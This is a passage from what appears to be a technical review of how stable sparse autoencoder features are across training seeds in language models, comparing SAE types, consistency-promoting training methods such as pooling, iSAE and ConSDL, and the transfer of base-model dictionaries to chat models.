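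About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average probability of recurring was 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the middle of the range as thinly populated, but by these cut-offs 38% of features belong to neither group. For the overall average to be 0.75, those features must recur in roughly 60% of runs on average. In a separate comparison across models, they report 45% stable and 8% unstable for what looks like the same set-up and don't explain the difference, so the shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

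Based on this average, a team that retrained the dictionary once could expect to find counterparts for about 12,300 of its 16,384 features, or 75%. That is much higher than the 42% on Pythia 160M, but Paulo and Belrose used a stricter definition of a match, and the Pythia dictionaries were twice as large and came from a different part of the model.

Some features had no counterpart in any of the 95 other dictionaries. This fits the floor Paulo and Belrose inferred from nine seeds, although it doesn't prove that such features never recur. A feature with a 1% chance of appearing in any given run would be missing from all 95 dictionaries more than a third of the time.

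Raising the 0.7 cut-off moves features from the stable group to the unstable one for every type of SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, but the ranking of the types stays the same. The share of features in each group is therefore more useful for comparing dictionaries than as an absolute figure.

### Removing stable and unstable features

If half of a dictionary recurs and a tenth does not, a team would want to know how much that tenth matters. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking features: they set the features' activations to zero and rebuilt the model's activation from the rest. They then measured explained variance and ran the splice test.

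Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues masked $4N$ unstable features for every $N$ stable ones, choosing both at random and repeating the draw ten times. Four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, so the 4:1 ratio if anything makes an effect easier to find for the unstable group.

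Masking the unstable features, even in large numbers, barely changed the explained variance and raised the next-token loss only modestly. Masking far fewer stable features worsened both much more.

The firing rates explain part of this. The 1,600 or so unstable features each fire on 0.18% of tokens, so only about 3 of the 64 features active on a typical token are unstable, while about 38 are stable. Unstable features therefore make up a tenth of the dictionary but closer to a twentieth of feature activations.

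Both measurements average over ordinary text, however, so a feature that matters a lot on a few unusual inputs would hardly affect them. The test shows that a dictionary's overall fit depends little on its unstable features, but it can't show that each of them is safe to ignore.

### Labels for stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, write a label for each feature of one dictionary and then score that label by detection. Stable features scored higher, and a perfect score was about 4.5 times as common among them. Each score is based on only 14 excerpts, so it is a rough measure for any single feature.

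Labels for unstable features tend to concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "wr", while labels for stable features more often concern what words do in a sentence, such as reflexive pronouns or phrases that refer back to something already mentioned. Among labels that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appears in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

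The difference is large enough to predict stability from the labels alone. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 100 labels that they had sorted into two unnamed groups, one stable and one unstable, and asked it to sort 100 more. It got 88% right. A team with only one dictionary could therefore use its labels to flag features that may not recur, at least for the type of SAE and text that Gerasimov and colleagues used.

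Unstable features still often have good labels. The labels of 1,020 unstable features, probably more than 60% of them, score above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's Supreme Court feature was a similar case.

### The random-weights control

A good label score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For some copies, they drew every weight from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, so these copies had learned nothing about language.

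They scored labels mainly by fuzzing, which means highlighting some tokens in excerpts and having a language model judge whether the highlights mark where the feature fired. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred scored close to chance, so the test can distinguish structure from noise.

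Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Any given word is rare, and a random network still maps it to a consistent activation, so an SAE can find a feature for it. Their measurements of which tokens activate each feature support this. In the trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they still respond to only one or a few.

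Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and added the stability test. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 again produced features whose labels could score well. But the share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features dominated across a wide range of cosine cut-offs. Reappearance across seeds therefore distinguishes the trained model from the random one, which detection scores do not. Training with two or three extra seeds before committing to a library would show a team whether its dictionary is as unreliable as the one from the random model.

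### SAE type, training time and model

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2 layer 7. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features per token to $k$ across a batch. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
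|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU dictionary with 62 active features had almost no unstable features but explained much less of the variance than the TopK dictionary with 64. Gerasimov and colleagues read this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. But the ReLU dictionary with 91 active features explained nearly the same variance as the TopK dictionary with 32 and was still far more stable. In that comparison, the ReLU dictionary gave up sparsity instead, since it needed almost three times as many active features.

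JumpReLU may be the best compromise in the table. With 93 active features, it matches the explained variance of TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features. BatchTopK's figures are almost the same as TopK's, which suggests that the fixed limit on active features causes the instability, however it is applied.

These figures support Paulo and Belrose over Song and colleagues on whether ReLU or TopK dictionaries are more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that revives dead features, which is consistent with dead features having caused the disagreement.

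Longer training reduces instability only up to a point. In the main TopK set-up, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Training for ten times as long as the standard runs lowered the unstable share by less than two percentage points. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

The results also vary between models, layers and dictionary sizes. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the unstable share and the second the stable share, all for TopK SAEs:

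| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% / 33.9% | 16.1% / 35.6% | 8.8% / 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% / 48.4% | 3.5% / 47.0% | 4.0% / 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% / 51.3% | 9.6% / 56.9% | 46.8% / 31.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% / 68.1% | 0.8% / 62.9% | 2.0% / 50.9% |

Gemma 2 2B, the largest model here, has the fewest unstable features, which is mildly encouraging for larger models. But its activations have 2,304 dimensions, three times as many as GPT-2's, so a dictionary of a given size is smaller relative to the model. Gemma's share of stable features falls steadily as the dictionary grows.

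For one family of SAEs, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768, though the largest also had twice as many active features per token. Of the 4,096 features in the middle dictionary, 73% also had a match in every larger dictionary. The features of a fairly small dictionary may therefore be good ones to label, since most of them recur both with a new seed and in larger dictionaries.

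No experiment on a model larger than Gemma 2 2B has used enough seeds to estimate the probability that a feature reappears. For Llama 3 8B, the only result is the 30% overlap between two seeds.

### Unstable features span a shared region

An unstable feature could be missing from the next dictionary because the new SAE doesn't cover that part of the activation space, or because it covers it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues examined the decoder vectors of the unstable features as a group to find out which.

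They first asked how many dimensions each group fills. Their measure, effective rank, uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix whose columns are the decoder vectors. Each singular value says how strongly the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular axes:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank of a set of vectors is $n$ if they extend equally along $n$ axes and not at all along the others. For groups of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features.

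Gerasimov and colleagues then took the main axes of the unstable features in one dictionary and found that they captured nearly as much of the unstable features in another dictionary as that dictionary's own main axes did. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors, and it worked almost as well on a dictionary from another seed as on the one it was trained on. Unstable features therefore fill largely the same region from run to run, even though their individual directions change.

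That region is still large, since an effective rank of 59% to 65% corresponds to roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. Knowing the region therefore gives little information about which directions a new dictionary will contain. A team couldn't use it to transfer labels, but could use it to learn which parts of the activation space its labels describe poorly.

### A synthetic model of the shared region

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to test whether sharing a region is enough to make features unstable. The data had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs on this data with several seeds.

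The 80 generic features recurred almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs still learned a plane that resembled the true one, and the planes from different seeds were more alike than expected by chance.

The geometry of a plane shows why. An SAE can only add positive amounts of its features, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in a plane, for instance three spaced 120 degrees apart. Each point is then a positive mixture of the two directions it lies between. Rotating all three directions by the same angle leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so the rotation the SAE learns depends on its starting weights.

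The spark condition from Song and colleagues' theory also fails here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. With eight features active at a time, a data point contains on average 1.6 of the 20 features in the plane. Two such features sum to another point in the plane, so the SAE has no simple way to identify which two produced it.

The data did contain some information about the true features. Gerasimov and colleagues selected points where exactly one unstable feature fired and subtracted the rest of the reconstruction, which left a vector close to one of the 20 true features. Clustering these vectors gave directions that matched the true features much better than the SAE's own directions did. But the method requires knowing how many true features there are. Putting the improved directions back into the SAE and retraining its encoder also did not increase the explained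 variance.

The synthetic model shows that a shared region can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Concepts as curved surfaces

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a related reason why different seeds produce different features. They argue that many concepts vary continuously and that a model represents them as curved, low-dimensional surfaces, or manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours, temperatures and years also form smooth shapes. Moving an activation from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

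In their model, an activation is a sum of points from a few such surfaces:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the surface for concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. If every surface is a straight ray, this becomes the usual picture of one direction per concept.

An SAE can represent a curved surface in more than one way. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features acts as coordinates for the whole surface, and all of them contribute at every point. In shattering, each feature covers its own patch. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many features cover overlapping patches. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. The reconstruction of a surface kept improving as they added features, even when there were already many more features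 than dimensions in the surface.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, uses temperature as an example. One feature, with a label about cold weather, fires at one end of the surface, and another, with a label about extreme heat, fires at the other. A second training run might divide the same range into frost, mild days and heatwaves. All the labels in both dictionaries would be accurate, but few features in one dictionary would closely match a feature in the other.

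On this view, different seeds can divide the same surface in different but equally valid ways, and a library would carry over better if its entries were groups of features. Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder cosine similarity failed to group the features belonging to one surface, while statistics on which features tend to fire together, or tend not to, grouped them much more clearly.

They offer this as an explanation of earlier results on seeds, but the experiments in their main text compare SAE designs, not seeds. Some of those experiments suggest that the divisions aren't entirely arbitrary. To represent years, most of the SAEs learned some features that each fire on years ending in a particular digit and others that indicate the decade.

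### A physics network with almost no shared features

If the same region can support many dictionaries, a finding about what a network does might hold even when the features behind it don't recur. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, report a case of this in small networks that learn to solve differential equations, such as those for heat flow or a travelling wave. For each of six equations, they trained networks with three seeds, then trained three 512-feature ReLU SAEs on each network.

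Hardly any features matched. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine was 0.35, and 1.5% of pairs exceeded 0.7. The activations had only 128 dimensions, where the best of 512 random directions would typically reach about 0.27, so the agreement was barely above chance. The ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 gave very different results. One possible reason is that each activation here depends on just two inputs, position and time. The activations therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface, where Bhalla and colleagues would expect many equally good ways to divide the surface into features.

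For each physical quantity, such as wave height, Patil and colleagues then found the feature that tracked it best, removed it, and measured where the network's output changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the domain, compared with 59% when they removed components from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They conclude that this localisation is stable across seeds although the features are not.

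The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They measured stability across seeds of the physics network, and the procedure they describe uses only the first of the three SAEs for the removals. They report a spread across seeds below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main results list spreads between 0.11 and 0.33. By their own definition, the features that tracked a physical quantity also had slightly less concentrated effects, on average, than randomly chosen features of similar strength. The idea is worth testing on language models, most directly by repeating each removal with the corresponding feature from every seed.

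### Predicting stability from one run

Training 96 dictionaries, or even three, takes a lot of compute at the scale of a frontier model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether measurements from a single run could identify the features that will recur. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M, using three seeds. They called a feature stable if it had a counterpart at 0.7 in both other dictionaries and unstable if it had one in neither, and they excluded features with a counterpart in only one.

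They measured six properties of each feature within its own dictionary:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires when active
- how much the reconstruction error grows without it
- the length of its encoder row
- its encoder bias, which sets how easily it fires
- neighbour crowding, the average cosine between its decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary

A simple classifier combining the six measures reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. AUROC is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, where 0.5 is guessing. Neighbour crowding was the best single measure at 0.816, followed by the effect on reconstruction at 0.802.

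Crowded features recurred more than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated directions to recur because every run would have to find them, and crowded regions to leave room for different choices. The result fits poorly with the plane in the synthetic model, where the closely packed features are the unstable ones.

A crowded feature might simply be more likely to have a feature pointing in a nearby direction in the other dictionary, whether or not the two features do the same job. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two SAEs can both reconstruct the activations perfectly while a feature in one points the same way as a feature in the other but never fires on the same input. Two features can also always fire together but point at right angles.

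Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the matched features fire. Among stable features, the median correlation between a feature's activations and its counterpart's was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Agreement was highest for the most crowded features. So on Pythia 70M, a match at 0.7 usually found a feature that responds to the same text. This supports reusing labels for stable features, but it doesn't test the shared-region account of the unstable ones, which have no match to compare.

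Any one-to-one test also has trouble with features that split. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if one feature in the first dictionary becomes two in the second, each responsible for half of its activity, its activation similarity with each half is only about 0.71. With four equal parts, the similarity drops to 0.5. They propose a comparison that can divide a feature's activity among several counterparts, weighted by how much each feature contributes. A team could then transfer an old label to a group of new features instead of discarding it because no single feature met the similarity threshold.

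The classifier also works on models it was not trained on. Lim and colleagues fitted it on Pythia 70M and tested it on larger models, after rescaling the six measurements to the new model's typical values:

| Model tested | Classifier from Pythia 70M | Classifier trained on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.772 | 0.823 |

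The rescaling requires no extra seeds, but it is essential when the classifier is applied to a different family of models. Without it, the score on GPT-2 fell to 0.414, which is worse than guessing. The amount of SAE training also matters. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same model's dictionaries after a billion tokens, because far fewer features were stable early in training.

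A team could therefore train several seeds on a small model, fit the classifier there, and use it to decide which labels in a single large dictionary to check carefully. Lim and colleagues tested only TopK SAEs in the middle layers of models with at most 410 million parameters. They also found that only 3.4% of features were stable at $k = 256$, compared with 64% at $k = 64$. Most features at $k = 256$ were dead, but only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

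Their runs, like those of Gerasimov and colleagues, all used the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes dictionaries easier to match. A team that retrains on fresh or reshuffled data should expect to keep fewer features than these experiments suggest.

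## Training methods meant to give the same dictionary every time

Several groups have tried to get the same dictionary from every seed, either by selecting features after training or by adding constraints during training. If one of their methods worked on large models, a team could retrain a dictionary and keep most of its labels.

### Pooling features from several seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues selected features from several GPT-2 dictionaries after training, without changing how each dictionary was trained. They went through the features one at a time, adding a feature to a pool only if its cosine similarity with every feature already there was below 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled feature recurs across the source dictionaries, put the 16,384 that recurred most often into a new SAE, and trained it for about 2 million more tokens.

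The share of unstable features in the new dictionary fell as the number of source dictionaries grew, and a modest number of sources was enough to make that share small. Explained variance was almost the same as for an ordinary TopK SAE. A dictionary built from the least frequent pooled features did worse than an SAE trained from random starting weights for the same 2 million tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran four tests from *SAEBench*. One of them, sparse probing, classifies texts using a single feature. Two others remove 20 features. One checks whether this takes out an unwanted cue, and the other checks whether it affects only the intended concept.

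| Test | Ordinary TopK SAE | Pooled dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Label score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing an unwanted cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Affecting only the intended concept | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled features were slightly better for reading the model's activations and slightly worse for changing its behaviour.

The extra training partly undid the selection. In one example, every selected feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before the extra training, but some had moved to less stable directions after it. Gerasimov and colleagues think this suggests that the less stable directions help reconstruction, so longer training might undo more of the gain.

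The method requires several full training runs. It also builds its dictionary from features that recur in ordinary dictionaries, which doesn't guarantee that it will produce the same dictionary each time. A more direct test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and compare them.

Gerasimov and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to errors in directions with little variation. This reduced the number of unstable features but substantially lowered explained variance.

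### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights. For a TopK SAE, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|E\|_2^2 + \|D\|_2^2\right)$$

where $\|E\|_2^2$ and $\|D\|_2^2$ are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights. The SAEs in the experiments on language models keep every decoder vector at length 1, so the decoder term is constant and only the encoder term has an effect. It shrinks the encoder rows of features that do little for the reconstruction, and many of those features die.

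The paper tested this on layer 3 of Pythia 70M with three seeds. The share of live features that met the strict definition of shared (a match on both encoder and decoder) rose from under 2% to about 35%.

But with 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features survived. The number of shared features therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, and most of the rise in the percentage came from losing features that weren't shared. The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from reaching a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn similar ones, but it leaves that comparison to future work. The explanation is plausible because Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree better.

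The paper also tested steering, in which the experimenter adds a feature's decoder vector to the activations while the model writes. GPT-5.1 judged whether the feature's concept showed up more in the steered text than in the unsteered text. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the regularised one. These rates cover only features that received a valid label. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary SAE did, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised one did. If the other 115 count as failures, the regularised rate drops to 8.0%, so the improvement in steering is less certain.

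The paper assesses overall quality with *SAEBench* measures, including loss recovered. Regularised SAEs were often among those with the best trade-offs. The clearest drawback is that about 90% of the features disappear, and a team may have needed some of them.

### Making the sparse code unique

Even if every run found the same dictionary, the same input might activate different features in each run. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The point (1.6, 0.8) is 1.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, and also the first plus the third. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the point exactly, so two SAEs with this dictionary could disagree about which features are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves that this can happen even when every feature is in use and the reconstruction is good. The paper proposes the identifiable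 SAE (iSAE), which changes the TopK design in two ways.

The first change allows negative activations. A TopK SAE can only add positive amounts of a feature, so it often needs two features pointing in opposite directions to represent a pair of opposite concepts. An iSAE keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, so one feature can represent both concepts.

The second is a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the condition

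$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Dz\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for a small $\delta$, which says that a code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length. If two different codes had the same reconstruction, their difference $z$ would have some length while $Dz$ would be zero, and the condition would fail. In the example, the difference is (0.6, 0.8, −1), and its reconstruction is exactly zero.

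Classical theory requires this condition for every sparse combination of features, which nobody can check in a large dictionary. The paper requires it only for combinations of features that occur together in pairs of codes from the data. Song and colleagues' theorem uses a spark condition for the same purpose, but that condition covers all combinations, and the theorem assumes perfect reconstruction.

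The paper reports that iSAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs and reconstruct better. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) independently tested both types on Pythia 160M, GPT-2 small and the image models CLIP and DINOv2, and found a smaller gain in stability. The average cosine between matched decoder vectors was 0.77 for iSAEs and 0.73 for TopK SAEs. On Pythia, iSAEs explained one or two percentage points less variance than TopK SAEs at every dictionary size and sparsity.

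It is less clear whether iSAE codes agree better. Choi and colleagues measure this by correlating the activations of matched features on the same inputs. For one large CLIP dictionary, they report an iSAE score of 0.37 in one table and 0.59 in another, while TopK scores 0.50 in both. The iSAE scores may differ because an iSAE feature can flip its sign between runs, and a correlation that ignores this would count the flipped feature as a disagreement.

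### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

Choi and colleagues trace part of the disagreement between seeds to the encoder. An SAE's encoder estimates the code in a single step, and the result is usually worse than the best code for that dictionary. Training then adjusts the dictionary to suit these poor codes.

They checked this on artificial data with 768 dimensions, 3,072 true features and about 60 active at a time. They froze the dictionary of a trained ReLU SAE and replaced the encoder's codes with codes optimised separately for each data point. The correlation with the true codes rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU SAE, and from 0.86 to 0.95 for a TopK SAE. With 12,288 true features, the TopK SAE's dictionary was so far from the true one that better codes made no difference. They concluded that the better codes have to be used during training.

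Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the code

$$z = \arg\min_{z \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz - c\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

with 30 to 50 steps of a standard algorithm called FISTA. The L1 penalty makes the activations too small, so ConSDL then keeps the same active features and recalculates their strengths without the penalty. Finally, it updates the dictionary with the codes held fixed. An extra loss term penalises features that are active on the same token and point in very similar directions.

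Choi and colleagues tested what each part adds on Pythia 160M, using 12,288 features with roughly 110 active per token:

| Version | Average decoder cosine | Explained variance | Dead features | Near-duplicate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding alone | 0.29 | 0.69 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| With recalculated strengths | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0 | 3,191 |
| Full method | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

The middle version scores slightly higher than the full method partly because it contains duplicate features. When Choi and colleagues merged features with a cosine similarity above 0.6, the middle version's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.79. A team comparing methods should therefore count duplicates as well as measure agreement.

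### The comparison on Pythia 160M

The fairest comparison of these methods on a language model comes from the same paper. Choi and colleagues trained each method with three seeds on layer 9 of Pythia 160M, using 500 million tokens. Their seeds changed the order of the text as well as the starting weights, which makes the test harder than those of Paulo and Belrose or Gerasimov and colleagues. With 3,072 features and about 32 active per token, they found:

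| Method | Code correlation | Average decoder cosine | Explained variance | Near-duplicate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 247 |
| TopK SAE | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 15 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0 |
| iSAE | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0 |
| ConSDL | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 6 |

A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once, so that the first part of the list can rebuild the activations without the rest.

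The plain ReLU SAE agreed best across seeds, just ahead of ConSDL, but explained six points less variance than TopK. ConSDL explained only two points less. These gaps may understate the loss in reconstruction quality, because the first token position in Pythia has an unusually large activation, and such outliers can dominate explained variance.

ConSDL's advantage over TopK in average decoder cosine grows with dictionary size. With 12,288 features and about 128 active, the average cosine was 0.81 for ConSDL and 0.61 for TopK, though TopK explained more variance (0.96 versus 0.93). The ReLU SAE was again close to ConSDL, with an average cosine of 0.80 and explained variance of 0.92.

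The paper's abstract reports that ConSDL improves decoder agreement by 17.6% and code agreement by 35.9%. These gains are relative to the average of six SAE designs. Relative to the best design on each measure, they are 1.9% and 13.3% overall, and −0.8% and 1.1% on Pythia alone. Most of the benefit is therefore in the image models. Choi and colleagues also tuned the sparsity penalties of ConSDL and the ReLU SAE for agreement between seeds, which probably favours both over designs with a fixed $k$.

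ConSDL needs far more compute than a TopK SAE. For a dictionary of 12,288 features on Pythia, training took about ten times as long per token, and reading features from new text took about 22 times as long. A team trains the dictionary only once, but a monitoring tool that runs on every token would be slowed for as long as it is in use.

A consistent dictionary may also change when it is enlarged. On the four models, 45% to 55% of ConSDL's consistent features had at least two counterparts in a dictionary four times the size, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU SAEs. On Pythia, one ConSDL plant feature corresponded to four narrower features in the larger dictionary, on topics such as crops and flowers, while the larger ReLU SAE still had a nearly identical plant feature. A team that enlarged a ConSDL dictionary might have to replace one label with several.

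### Anchored and ordered features

Two earlier methods have less evidence behind them on language models. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, a clustering algorithm first reduces the activations to a set of typical points, and the decoder vectors are weighted averages of those points. Dictionaries from different runs on the same data can then differ much less.

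Fel and colleagues designed the method for vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from it on text activations, and Choi and colleagues couldn't get stable results in their set-up. The method is therefore currently a weak candidate for a language-model library.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, train an SAE so that progressively longer sections of its feature list, each starting from the top, can reconstruct the activation. The most useful features should then come first in every run. The usual matching methods already ignore feature order, so a fixed order helps reuse labels only if it also makes the feature directions more similar across runs. Matryoshka SAEs, which use a similar nested loss, had the lowest decoder agreement in the Pythia comparison. This is a reason for caution, though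 the comparison did not include the ordered method.

### Whether agreement means the features are right

A method can return the same dictionary every time because its constraints allow only one answer. In an extreme case, a researcher could give every run the same random decoder vectors, freeze them, and train only the encoder. The runs would agree perfectly, but the directions would contain no information about the model. Mutual Feature Regularization, a 2024 method, trains several SAEs in parallel with a loss that encourages them to find similar features, so agreement between those SAEs is not independent evidence that the features are real.

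The earlier example of features in a plane shows a less obvious way this could happen. Every rotation of the SAE's three directions fits that plane equally well, but a weight penalty or a set of anchor points might lead every run to the same rotation. The labels would then carry over from run to run, which is useful for a library. But the model might not use those three directions differently from any others, so a claim that it has a feature for a particular concept would depend on the training method.

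Pooling has a related weakness. All the source dictionaries come from the same SAE design, so a mistake that the design produces in every run would pass the selection.

The strongest evidence that agreement across seeds indicates correctness comes from artificial data. Choi and colleagues generated 16 datasets from known features, varying the number of features and how unevenly they occur. Methods that agreed more across seeds also came closer to the ground truth, with a correlation of 0.90 for decoder vectors and 0.99 for codes. However, these datasets consist of sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs and ConSDL assume. If a real model represents some concepts as curved surfaces, as Bhalla and colleagues argue, agreement might be a weaker sign of correctness. ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly on the artificial data, but its average decoder cosine across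 seeds on the four real models was 0.84. Choi and colleagues list departures from the sparse-sum assumption as one possible reason for the gap.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes agreement between training runs as a prerequisite for finding the true features. On that view, runs could still agree on features that the model doesn't use.

Tests of usefulness have so far shown much smaller gains than tests of agreement. Choi and colleagues used sparse probing on 113 text classification tasks, with dictionaries of 12,288 features for Pythia. With one feature per task, ConSDL scored 0.73, TopK 0.72 and ReLU 0.70. With five, TopK scored higher than ConSDL, at 0.80 to 0.78. Only the pooling and weight-regularisation experiments also tested interventions, and pooling did slightly worse on these than an ordinary SAE. The evidence for the iSAE mainly concerns stability and reconstruction.

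The random-weights control, in which most of the stable features of ordinary TopK SAEs disappeared, would also be a good check. If ConSDL or a weight penalty gave similar agreement on trained and random models, that agreement would be little evidence of what the trained model had learned.

### What happens when the model changes

All of these experiments compare runs on the same model, so they give little evidence about whether a dictionary would stay useful after the model is fine-tuned or replaced. Even features pooled from 96 GPT-2 dictionaries are directions in GPT-2's activation space. A more consistent training method could still make it easier to compare a dictionary trained on an old model with one trained on a new model.

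ConSDL's training settings need adjusting for each model. Its sparsity penalty ranged from 1.0 to 1.7 on Pythia 160M and from 2.95 to 12.5 on GPT-2 small, although both models have 768-dimensional activations. No ConSDL experiment used a model with billions of parameters, and Choi and colleagues say they can't tell whether its gains would hold at that scale.

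## Base-model dictionaries applied to chat-tuned, fine-tuned and pruned models

When a team runs a base model's dictionary unchanged on the chat model, each feature keeps its number and direction, so the team doesn't have to match features. It still has to check whether each feature fires on the same kind of text as it did in the base model.

### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat models

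In July 2024, a group of interpretability researchers published the first systematic test. They took the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B and trained one dictionary on each version, using a middle layer of the residual stream and text from the Pile. They then ran each dictionary on the other version. The results on the chat models, excluding a small number of extremely large activations, were:

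| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Active features per token | Explained variance | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat version | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | Base version | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat version | 27 | 76.1% | 0.43 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base version | 18 | 59.2% | 0.24 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Chat version | 60 | 79.1% | 0.06 |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base version | 219 | −1,499% | 6.99 |

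On Mistral, the base dictionary explained about eight percentage points less variance than the chat dictionary and used a quarter more active features. Both dictionaries raised the loss by nearly the same amount.

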